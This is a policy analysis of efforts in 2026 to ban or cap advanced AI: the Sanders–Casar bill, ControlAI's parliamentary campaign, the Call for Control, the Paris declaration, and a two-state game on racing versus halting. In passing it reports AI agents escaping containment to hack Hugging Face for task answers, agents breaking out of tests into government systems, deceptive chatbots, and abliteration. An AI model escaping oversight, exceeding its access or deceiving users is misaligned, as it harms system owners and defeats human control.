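### Whether the American bill would ban current AI

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would ban existing models, citing the sponsors' statement, when they announced the bill, that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. People might dispute how much help counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but a model that automates research would be illegal whatever the speed.

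Reason also objects that criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. If a company trained a large model knowing it might turn out to have a banned trait, a prosecutor could call that reckless.

Casar has replied to the broader charge by saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This would reassure a hospital that uses AI to read scans, but it doesn't help the leading laboratories. Another possible reply is that companies could keep their models by removing the banned traits under the department's supervision, but it would be very difficult to remove a general model's ability to speed up AI research without damaging its ability to program.

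The sponsors could also accept Reason's reading and defend it. Casar says companies have already built models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", so a law that exempted those models would not address his concern. The sponsors would then agree with Reason about what the bill covers and disagree about whether these models should be legal.

That defence works less well for deception. Users have caught chatbots deceiving them for years, including models far weaker than the ones that worry Casar. Read literally, the ban on possession could also apply to a student who has downloaded an open model. The sponsors could fix much of this by setting a minimum level of ability for each trait, but regulators would then need tests for each one.

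Casar has since suggested a narrower law, saying on a podcast in November 2026 that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the next Congress and might even attract Republicans. The existing bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it, so a new bill would need a definition. The new bill would affect current practice immediately. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that month that Anthropic's models were improving at certain tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research.

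Less demanding bills might get support from both parties. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reports that it would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

### A ladder from awareness to negotiation

ControlAI expects lawmakers to act once enough of them understand the danger and know that their colleagues do too. Briefings and endorsements are meant to create this common knowledge and so make debates and bills possible. The Future of Life Institute's open letters have a similar aim and have already influenced legislation. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate, quotes the 2023 pause letter and the Superintelligence Statement in its findings. The Senate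 referred the bill to a committee in March.

MIRI pays more attention to the later steps between governments. The campaigns' goals fit on one ladder:

| Rung | Position in early December 2026 | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lawmakers hear the case | Over 150 British parliamentarians briefed | Yes |
| 2. Lawmakers endorse a statement | Over 125 in Britain and 30 in Canada | Yes |
| 3. Legislatures debate the issue | Two Lords debates and a Commons amendment | Yes |
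| 4. Lawmakers introduce a ban | Bills in Britain and the United States | Yes |
| 5. Governments name extinction risk and act on it | Some non-binding declarations on severe risks | Partly |
| 6. A country enacts a ban or a cap | None | No |
| 7. A government formally proposes binding international limits | None | No |
| 8. Governments negotiate those limits | None | No |

The campaigns have therefore reached the fourth rung in two countries. They wouldn't necessarily have to take the remaining steps in order. Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China could negotiate before either had passed a ban at home, while Aguirre's plan starts with national caps. ControlAI is working at both the national and international levels, since its British bill would require the government to seek a treaty.

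All the progress on the early steps has come from Western democracies, where voters can write to their representatives and a backbencher can introduce a bill. MIRI's route needs China as much as it needs the United States, but ControlAI's method has no obvious equivalent there. A campaign in China would have to persuade officials and scientists who advise the Communist Party.

Two other goals are harder to place on the ladder because researchers can work towards them without any politician's support. One is to have a treaty text that governments could use in a crisis, and MIRI has already drafted one. The other is to finish the research on verification, which would make a treaty easier to accept but wouldn't give any government a reason to propose one.

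### Outputs and outcomes

Briefings measure ControlAI's activity, since it can hold more by hiring more staff. Endorsements are harder to win and at least show that lawmakers will take a public position. But lawmakers risked little by giving this endorsement, because it asked the government to keep an existing promise.

A few committed allies can produce debates and bills, so these may overstate a campaign's political progress. Sobel's bill needed one willing MP and a draft, which ControlAI supplied. Still, the bills gave two legislatures a concrete text to consider and brought the idea wider attention. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said that even if Sanders failed, his effort showed that he saw an audience for much more aggressive policy.

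An outcome would be a change in what governments or companies do, and the British government has changed little. The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, from December 2025, reports that the science department responded to the campaign by saying that Britain already had a range of rules for AI and that its position had not changed. Nine months later, when at least 125 lawmakers supported the statement, the government rejected the ban. Because the government's supporters make up most of the House of Commons, ControlAI would probably make more progress by persuading a few senior ministers than by doubling its signatories.

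The campaigns' ultimate goal is for companies to stop training more dangerous models. No company has stopped because of a British endorsement or an American bill. That is a harsh test for such young campaigns, but the models are improving in the meantime.

### What would have happened anyway

García Martínez accepts that ControlAI did not cause all of the change in Parliament. She also points to the growing harm from AI, such as sexualised deepfakes, and the speed at which AI has entered everyday life. Both would have made lawmakers more receptive even without briefings.

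Later events probably mattered more. In July 2026, the public learned that over 1,000 OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their task. OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. Sanders's office made this incident central to its case for the bill. It also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if they couldn't keep their models safe.

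British lawmakers were responding to similar incidents. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes AI agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. The committee found ten gaps in British safeguards, including no power to stop dangerous AI and no controls on training. It might well have reached those conclusions without ControlAI, and a power to stop particular systems would still be much weaker than a ban.

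*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares how quickly ControlAI recruited lawmakers with the record of eight other British campaigns, taking account of each campaign's staffing and initial advantages. It concludes that further funding for ControlAI's outreach is probably among the most cost-effective options for people who take extinction risk seriously. The comparison helps in judging how well ControlAI recruits, but recruitment is only an early step. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, one of the eight campaigns, is remembered because the Climate Change Act of 2008 followed it, and a list of supportive MPs would have mattered far less without the law.

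In a new country, ControlAI could measure its effect more directly by choosing at random which lawmakers to contact first and counting how often each group raised superintelligence over the following months. In Britain it has no comparison group because it approached every lawmaker. News about AI would reach both groups, so a difference between them would probably come from the briefings, though lawmakers talk to each other, which would make the difference somewhat less clear.

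### Sudden political will and signs of failure

No government has adopted the advocates' plans, but MIRI says that political will is missing for many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't." A frightening accident could change leaders' minds within weeks, and they would then look for people they trusted and a plan they could use. If so, briefings and draft treaties have value even while governments reject them.

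This is a reasonable argument for preparing, but it makes failure difficult to recognise, since campaigners can describe any year without results as preparation. The Hugging Face incident is a partial test. It was an alarming near miss of roughly the kind MIRI describes, and it made politicians act faster. Within two months, lawmakers had introduced an ambitious ban and a set of voluntary guidelines. But the incident didn't make the US or British government want a halt. President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly that September, and the British government turned down Sobel's ban.

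Advocates can reply that nobody died and that a worse accident would have a greater effect. That may be true, but a worse accident could also lead governments to adopt weaker measures, such as better security at the laboratories, or to take over the most powerful models themselves. If governments responded to a much worse accident in either way, even though treaty texts were finished and lawmakers had been briefed, that would be strong evidence against the campaigners' strategy.

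Smaller tests will come sooner. Casar expects that a narrow ban on recursive self-improvement could attract Republicans, so it would be a clear setback if he introduced one in 2027 and no Republicans joined him. In Britain, the campaign would be failing by its own standard if its list of supporters kept growing while ministers gave the same answer for another two or three years. A campaign that took a decade to win over a government would be too late if superintelligence arrived at the early end of Miotti's forecast.

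## What governments have endorsed so far

National leaders endorsed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026 and the Paris declaration in November. Both are international political statements on the most capable AI models and have no legal force. Neither would limit training compute or prohibit superintelligence. Neither the United States nor China has signed either text.

### The Call for Control

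Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched the call on 21 September, as the UN General Assembly's week of leaders' speeches began. The signatories give their reasons in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace society's ability to manage the risks. The leaders made three requests:

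- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

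The third request comes closest to the treaty drafts, since a cap would need an institution of this kind. But the leaders asked states only to explore the idea, and they named no thresholds. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting of states, which might agree to stop a project, but the call gives them no rule for doing so. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, a developer that crossed the training threshold would be breaking the law, and inspectors could stop the run.

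Unlike a compute cap, capability thresholds don't weaken as training methods improve. A model that can break into a power grid is equally dangerous whether it took 10²⁶ FLOP to train or 10²⁴. But developers can test for an ability only once a model has it, so states would convene after someone had built the system they were worried about.

The first request has a similar weakness, because a laboratory could use a model internally for months, including to build the next one, before testing it for deployment. It is also unclear who would make the testing mandatory, since the leaders addressed the request to companies and only governments can impose such a requirement.

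The call mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. Its broadest principle is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Someone who thinks nobody could control a superintelligence may read this as a reason to prohibit one, while a company that expects to control its systems can accept the principle and keep developing them.

Published counts of the signatories differ. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. The official list has 22 names, including Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and two leaders from Finland. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries a day later, and *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) gave 22. Both probably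 counted names rather than countries, the first without von der Leyen and the second with her. The call stayed open for endorsement, so other leaders may have joined since.

The 20 countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc listed the main absentees as the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India.

### The United Nations in 2026

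The UN had already held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, this was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, and the second session will be in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly created the dialogue by resolution, and could open negotiations on a cap the same way.

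AI then dominated the opening week of the General Assembly in September. According to Aguirre, a UN-backed scientific panel warned on the first day that existing safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face hack. In his farewell speech the next day, António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI development. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, and Stubb also pressed for stronger controls.

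Guterres's phrase is weaker than a demand for a halt. It could cover the decade-long slowdown in AI 2040, the employees' request for tools to steer automated research, or a modest delay before each release. His November request for a framework within a year didn't specify a limit on training either. A Secretary-General speaks for the organisation, not for any member state, so even a detailed proposal from him would have needed a government to take it up.

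On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face addressed the Security Council and called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These measures would be as useful under a licensing system as under a cap.

The Security Council matters to advocates of a halt because its decisions can bind every UN member, including states that never joined a treaty. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, as can Britain, France and Russia, so the council can't impose a limit on either of the two leading AI powers against its will.

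According to *We must pressure AI companies*, a Future of Life Institute statement (Brakel, 2026), Altman and Amodei had also proposed that inspectors work on site to test the safety of their companies' systems. This would be a step towards the access that MIRI's draft requires, but instead of testing what a model can do, treaty inspectors would have to establish how much compute went into it and whether other chips are running elsewhere.

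### The Paris declaration

Macron hosted the next meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that around 50 people joined the discussions by video, including Altman, Amodei and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

An early list of signatories named fewer governments than a later one. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies, along with four civil-society signatories, and noted that the list was still changing. The fullest list of governments is in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the following day:

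| | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Governments | France, Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands, Bahrain, Sierra Leone |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs |

The Japanese company Sakana AI was on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. Five of the nine governments had also signed the Call for Control, so 24 countries appear on at least one of the two lists. Britain, France and Japan, which had not signed in September, joined in Paris, while Germany, Australia and most of the other September signatories did not. Stanciuc notes that Google and Meta hadn't signed either.

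The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. It would cover misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and loss of control over a model. They also agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, leaving out sensitive details, and to create a shared public repository.

In the second commitment, on responsibility, signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and independent experts would check the models. The declaration doesn't establish a minimum, so the strictness depends on the country. A developer whose government has set no standards has little to comply with.

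Developers also promise to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down any model within their control, "including during training and internal use". This goes further than the Call for Control, which deals with testing before deployment. Any halt would need such mechanisms, but the developers didn't agree on when to use them. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading companies had promised to set their own risk limits and not to develop a model if they couldn't keep it within those limits. The Paris text cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork but adds no shared limits.

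The phrase "within their control" excludes models whose weights are already public. The developers acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's trained refusals, but want to preserve the benefits of open development.

Under the third commitment, governments, researchers and developers would share information about serious incidents and set up early-warning systems. Governments would offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protect them from retaliation. MIRI's draft would also offer them asylum. This incident reporting resembles the hotlines and disclosures in the second stage of MIRI's path, but that stage begins with the United States and China, and neither country signed.

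The published versions also differ by one potentially important word, "verification". The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. None of the three commitments provides a way for one state to verify what another is doing, so the addition states an aim but doesn't yet create a duty.

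### The texts compared with a treaty

Three days after the Paris meeting, the British and Norwegian AI ministers signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). It shows what two governments active in AI safety were ready to put in writing. The table compares all three texts with MIRI's draft.

| | Call for Control | Paris declaration | UK–Norway statement | MIRI's draft treaty |
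|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | No | No | No, as it states expressly | Yes, for states that join |
| Does it limit training compute? | No | No | No | Yes, at 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Does it prohibit superintelligence? | No, but AI must stay under human control | No, but developers must be able to shut models down | No | Yes |
| Does it provide verification between states? | Only through an institution that states would explore creating | No, although it calls for urgent results | No, only exchanges on testing and evaluation | Yes, through chip tracking and inspections |
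| Does it name an enforcer? | No | National authorities, for their own standards | No | Yes, an Executive Council and the member states |

The Paris declaration is not legally binding, although it uses the language of commitment throughout. Heads of government signed it alongside company executives, and it has no procedure for ratification or withdrawal and no date of entry into force. A government that ignored it would face criticism but would not be breaking a treaty.

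The British and Norwegian ministers wrote that their statement "does not create rights or obligations" under international or domestic law. They agreed to strengthen dialogue on the governance of advanced AI, share experience of testing models, and explore faster cooperation on compute infrastructure and the joint development of AI for defence. Norway, which helped launch the Call for Control, was looking to expand computing power rather than limit it. A country can still want more domestic compute while supporting a cap on the largest training runs, since it can use data centres for public services or for running existing models.

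### The American and Chinese positions

Euronews' *Killer robots or super intelligence* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected global control of AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, while other leaders called for cooperation. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) reports that he promoted "Super Intelligence" while they asked for safeguards. His rejection of global control was established US policy, as his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council a year earlier that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

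Bessent's presence at the Paris talks shows that the administration is willing to discuss AI safety with other governments, at least informally. A deal need not involve a UN body, and an American president might find the two-member council in MIRI's draft easier to accept than an institution open to 193 states. But Trump has not offered to negotiate limits on training in any format, and his objection to international control seems to cover them.

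China has been more favourable to international institutions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, from October 2023, states that AI should always remain under human control and supports talks within the UN on an international body to govern it. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. These positions are close to the third request in the Call for Control, so China's absence from the list is more notable than that of the United States.

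However, neither Chinese proposal includes a compute cap or a halt. The 2023 initiative also objects to countries using technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain, a complaint aimed largely at American chip controls. MIRI's draft might partly address this by giving China an equal say over exports of chip-making equipment. But in return, China would have to accept American inspectors in its data centres, and its general support for an international body doesn't show that it would.

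The United States and China have talked about AI directly. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year their presidents reached the understanding on nuclear weapons that MIRI wants to build on. Both had also signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to cooperate on the risks. The declaration was no more binding than the 2026 texts and its promises were less detailed, but the two countries on which a halt would most depend had both signed it. By the summer of 2026, Brookings saw the divide between them widening.

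### Whether any signatory is a state sponsor

Signing these texts did not make any government a state sponsor, because none of the texts proposes a binding cap or halt.

Norway and Finland come closest to sponsoring binding limits on AI training. They persuaded leaders on several continents to ask UN members to explore an institution with a role in verification. To become sponsors, they would have to propose, for example, a General Assembly resolution to open talks on such limits. Mexico, Austria and four other countries did the equivalent for nuclear weapons in 2016. France organised a meeting and a declaration but has not made such a proposal either.

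Britain has announced the most ambitious next step. Stanciuc reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement while Britain presides over the G20, the group of major economies that includes the United States and China. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) described the British aim as taking international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Such standards could lead to binding limits, but they could equally cover only how developers test models they remain free to build. Burnham's government has rejected the domestic ban in Alex Sobel's bill, which would also have required the government to seek a worldwide ban.

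At least one senior official has gone further than these governments. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, urged countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until researchers have made it safe. But Türk represents a UN office, so he can't commit a state, and neither can a retired minister such as Des Browne.

Governments have been more willing to seek binding rules on autonomous weapons, a narrower use of AI. In September 2026, six governments co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument on these weapons. It would be a clear change from governments' record so far if they publicly called for similar talks on training limits and then made a formal proposal.

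### How advocates judged the texts

In *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), experts called Støre's appeal toothless, and Professor Morten Goodwin said it had no real power. After the Paris meeting, Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, thought the declaration made there was toothless too. The criticism accurately describes both texts. Still, the Call for Control had some diplomatic effect, because seven weeks later the signatories in Paris named it among the efforts they were building on.

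The Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' concern but wanted more than statements. Aguirre, its president, wrote that calls for pacing were welcome, "but the urgency of our shared situation requires practical solutions". He asked every country to do four things:

- license AI companies, which would have to guarantee before development and again before release that their systems are safe and controllable
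- make companies liable for serious harm and executives criminally liable
- halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement
- exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from their markets

Governments could start on these national measures without waiting for the United States or China. The last is especially relevant to the countries that signed the Call for Control. Germany or Australia can't halt a training run in Texas, but either could refuse to let the company sell the resulting model to its citizens. The pressure this created would depend on how many large markets acted together. It would do little to stop a company from developing a model purely for its own research.

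Brakel, the institute's policy director, called the proposals for inspectors and an international institution "excellent first steps". He wanted governments to limit recursive self-improvement immediately and to invest in verification hardware, so that a deal including both China and the United States would be possible later. He also warned them not to give AI companies a liability shield. The Paris signatories left the question of a shield open. They want the law to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, both to protect those affected and to give companies legal certainty. Either a strict liability rule or a cap on damages would provide that certainty.

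AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with CeSIA and The Future Society during the General Assembly, similarly urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Less than seven weeks later, AI Safety Connect was among the civil-society signatories of the Paris declaration, which contains no such limit.

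## What keeps governments from sponsoring a cap or a halt

By early December 2026 no government had formally proposed a binding limit on AI training, although polls showed that the public was worried and 24 countries had backed at least one of the year's two declarations on advanced AI. Observers variously blame fear of losing a race, disbelief in the risk, economic and military stakes, industry influence, doubts about verification, disputed definitions, and how much harder it is to sponsor a treaty than to sign a letter. If one of these were the main obstacle, certain governments would behave differently from others, so comparing governments can help rule out some of the explanations.

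### Fear of losing a race

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down. When a reporter asked President Trump about it the next day, he said he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but worried about losing America's edge.

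*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the view that countries should race to build AGI, but sets out the four assumptions behind it. These are that developers can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it first will be able to dominate every other state, that a country's security therefore depends on who gets there first, and that at least one rival is racing or soon will be. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China followed this reasoning when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

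A government held back mainly by this fear of losing the race would refuse to stop alone but would take an interest in a joint, verified halt, because its rivals would have to stop too. The United States has had chances to explore one. On the weekend of Trump's remarks, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over his concerns about AI, urged the United States and China to slow down together. Xi Jinping was due at the White House later that month. Around the time of his visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which resembles an early stage of MIRI's path to a treaty, but neither government proposed limits on training.

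Fear of a rival explains why neither country will stop first, but it doesn't fully explain why neither has proposed stopping together. One reason may be that the leading country would give up more in a joint halt, because it would lose its lead. But China is behind and would give up less, and it hasn't proposed a halt either.

### A two-state game

A simple game shows how this fear interacts with beliefs about the risk. Two states each choose to halt or to race, and *p* is the chance of a catastrophe if anyone races. The payoffs are invented for illustration:

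| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 each |
| One races alone | 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* for the racer |
| One halts alone | −5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* for the state that halts |
| Both race | 2(1 − *p*) − 100*p* each |

A catastrophe costs each state 100, whoever caused it. If there is no catastrophe, a lone racer gains 10 from its dominance and the other state loses 5. Two racers gain 2 each, because they get better AI but neither gets ahead. At four levels of risk, the payoffs are:

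| Chance of catastrophe | Both halt | Lone racer | Lone halter | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 8.9 | −5.95 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0 | 4.5 | −9.75 | −3.1 |
| 10% | 0 | −1 | −14.5 | −8.2 |
| 20% | 0 | −12 | −24 | −18.4 |

Below about 2%, both states do better if both race than if both halt, so neither wants a treaty. Between 2% and 9%, both would prefer a joint halt, but each could gain by breaking it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent the case for racing.

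If the risk of catastrophe is above about 9%, a state expects to lose by racing even if the other halts, so each will halt if it is sure the other will. Neither will halt alone, because that wouldn't make catastrophe less likely while the other is racing, and joining the race at least avoids being dominated. Both may therefore keep racing out of mistrust. At a 10% risk, a state needs to be about 86% sure that the other will halt for halting to be the better choice. At 20%, it needs to be only about 32% sure.

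Inspections matter most in the middle range of risk. If the risk is 5%, cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have about a 59% chance of catching it early enough for the other state to start racing too. At 3%, they need about an 86% chance. Below 2%, no inspection system would help, because neither state wants the deal.

The two governments may also disagree about how large the risk is. If one thinks it is 1% and the other 20%, the first will race whatever the second does. The second, knowing this, will race as well, so the less worried government in effect decides for both.

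The game assumes that a second racer does not increase the danger, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing leads developers to sacrifice safety for speed. Suppose one racer creates a 5% risk and two competing racers create 15%. Racing against a rival then has a payoff of −13.3 and halting alone has a payoff of −9.75, so a state would do better to halt even if the other continued. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept, however, that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. They consider such certainty implausible and point out that a country can influence its opponent's choice.

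Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that *p* is not fixed, because the risk depends on how carefully people build the technology, and calls it a mistake to imagine AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". A president who believed that American companies were careful and Chinese ones were not might prefer an American lead to any halt.

The payoff of zero for a joint halt is also too simple. It leaves out the medical and economic benefits that both countries would forgo, the leader's extra loss, and the chance that the halt would collapse. Real governments can also slow down by degrees and respond to each other over years, while their companies, their voters and other countries pursue their own aims.

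### Disbelief in the risk

At an Irish golf resort in September, Trump blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He called the dire warnings exaggerated, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He seems to put the risk below 2%, and in the game a treaty has no appeal at that level, however good the inspections are.

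A government that doubts the danger is likely to accept weak measures even after an alarming incident. The White House's response to the summer's AI safety failures fits this expectation. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The accord calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and refers vaguely to future laws.

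On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. He would be unlikely to choose that name for a technology he was promoting if he feared superintelligence.

But people who take the risk seriously also keep building AI. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe that affects all of civilisation. They also report that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying the race would happen without him. Both men behave like players in the top range of the game who expect the others to race. A president who came to share their view of the danger might also choose to race.

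The leaders of Norway and Finland warned publicly that AI development could outpace society's ability to manage the risks, but they did not propose binding limits. Disbelief doesn't explain their inaction either. They may believe in the danger but not be convinced that it is urgent or that a treaty would reduce it.

### Economic and military stakes

A cap on training compute would threaten very large investments. Basu reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Both valuations depend on the companies training better models, and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid the training runs that investors are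 paying for.

If these stakes were the main obstacle, resistance would be greatest in the countries with the largest AI industries and the most to gain militarily. The United States fits this pattern. Trump has kept supporting data centres even though, as Superville and Tang report, politicians from both parties are distancing themselves from the projects before an election. Military stakes seem to have a similar effect in talks on autonomous weapons, where the countries with the technology are the reluctant ones.

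By the same reasoning, countries without a frontier developer should be free to sponsor a cap, but none has. The stakes can explain why the United States and perhaps China haven't sponsored one, but not why most other governments haven't.

### Industry influence and the company leaders

In September 2026, several AI company leaders asked for a slowdown and the president turned them down. This was an unusual test of many critics' assumption that governments avoid strict rules because AI companies oppose them.

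Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for his change of mind. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. The second reason was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access to their work, like that of an employee.
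- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from today's models in an extra year or two. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk publicly agreed with him. But Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so the three leaders were not endorsing a halt.

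David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told them they could do it themselves by agreeing not to build superintelligence. He has a point, since no law obliges a company to train a larger model. But a company that slows down alone would lose customers and staff to competitors while the danger remained. An agreement between competitors would avoid that but might break competition law, which is probably what Amodei meant when he called some forms of coordination "legally challenging".

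Amodei's second essay, in November, turned these ideas into an outline for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of frontier development in general. He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter article, that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait to itself. ControlAI's plan targets the same activity, but it would ban AI from any major role in improving AI instead of imposing a delay.

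In the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. A verified global halt would address only the first, by preventing every state from building it, so better inspections alone should not change his mind. His case depends heavily on the third reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

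His motives are also open to question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A general slowdown might benefit the leading company. But permanent outside evaluators are a burden, and Anthropic accepted them without waiting for its competitors.

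The US government has not simply followed its leading AI companies. Trump played down the September appeal within a day, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". The industry is also divided. Parekh describes Amodei and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, as on opposite sides all year over China and open-source AI. Huang sat beside Trump when the companies signed the White House accord. Perhaps the administration listens to the companies that prefer speed, though Huang's presence at the signing doesn't show who persuaded whom.

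Company influence could also narrow the options politicians consider. Even the company leaders who wanted to slow down asked for evaluators, standards and delays, so a politician who consults only the industry will hear no case for a halt. Campaigners make that case, but politicians can dismiss it more easily when the most worried company head calls a pause undesirable.

### Verification and definitions

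A government that wanted a halt but doubted inspectors' ability to enforce it could start by funding research on inspections and proposing talks about them. The signatories in Paris called for progress on verification, so some governments may be in this position. But neither Trump nor Johnson mentioned verification in the September remarks that Superville and Tang report. They talked about China and about fears being exaggerated, and even perfect inspections would not resolve objections to the whole idea of a halt.

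Governments have also been willing to seek binding rules that would be at least as hard to check. A drone that waits for a person's approval before firing can look the same as one that doesn't, because the difference may be only in the software. Even so, nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on autonomous weapons in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

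Disagreement over definitions is one obstacle. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements would start regulating models at anything from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only pretraining, or also later training and the computation used to run a model. Trump's order made "Super Intelligence" the official American term for AI in general, so a treaty banning superintelligence would now have to specify that it did not ban all AI.

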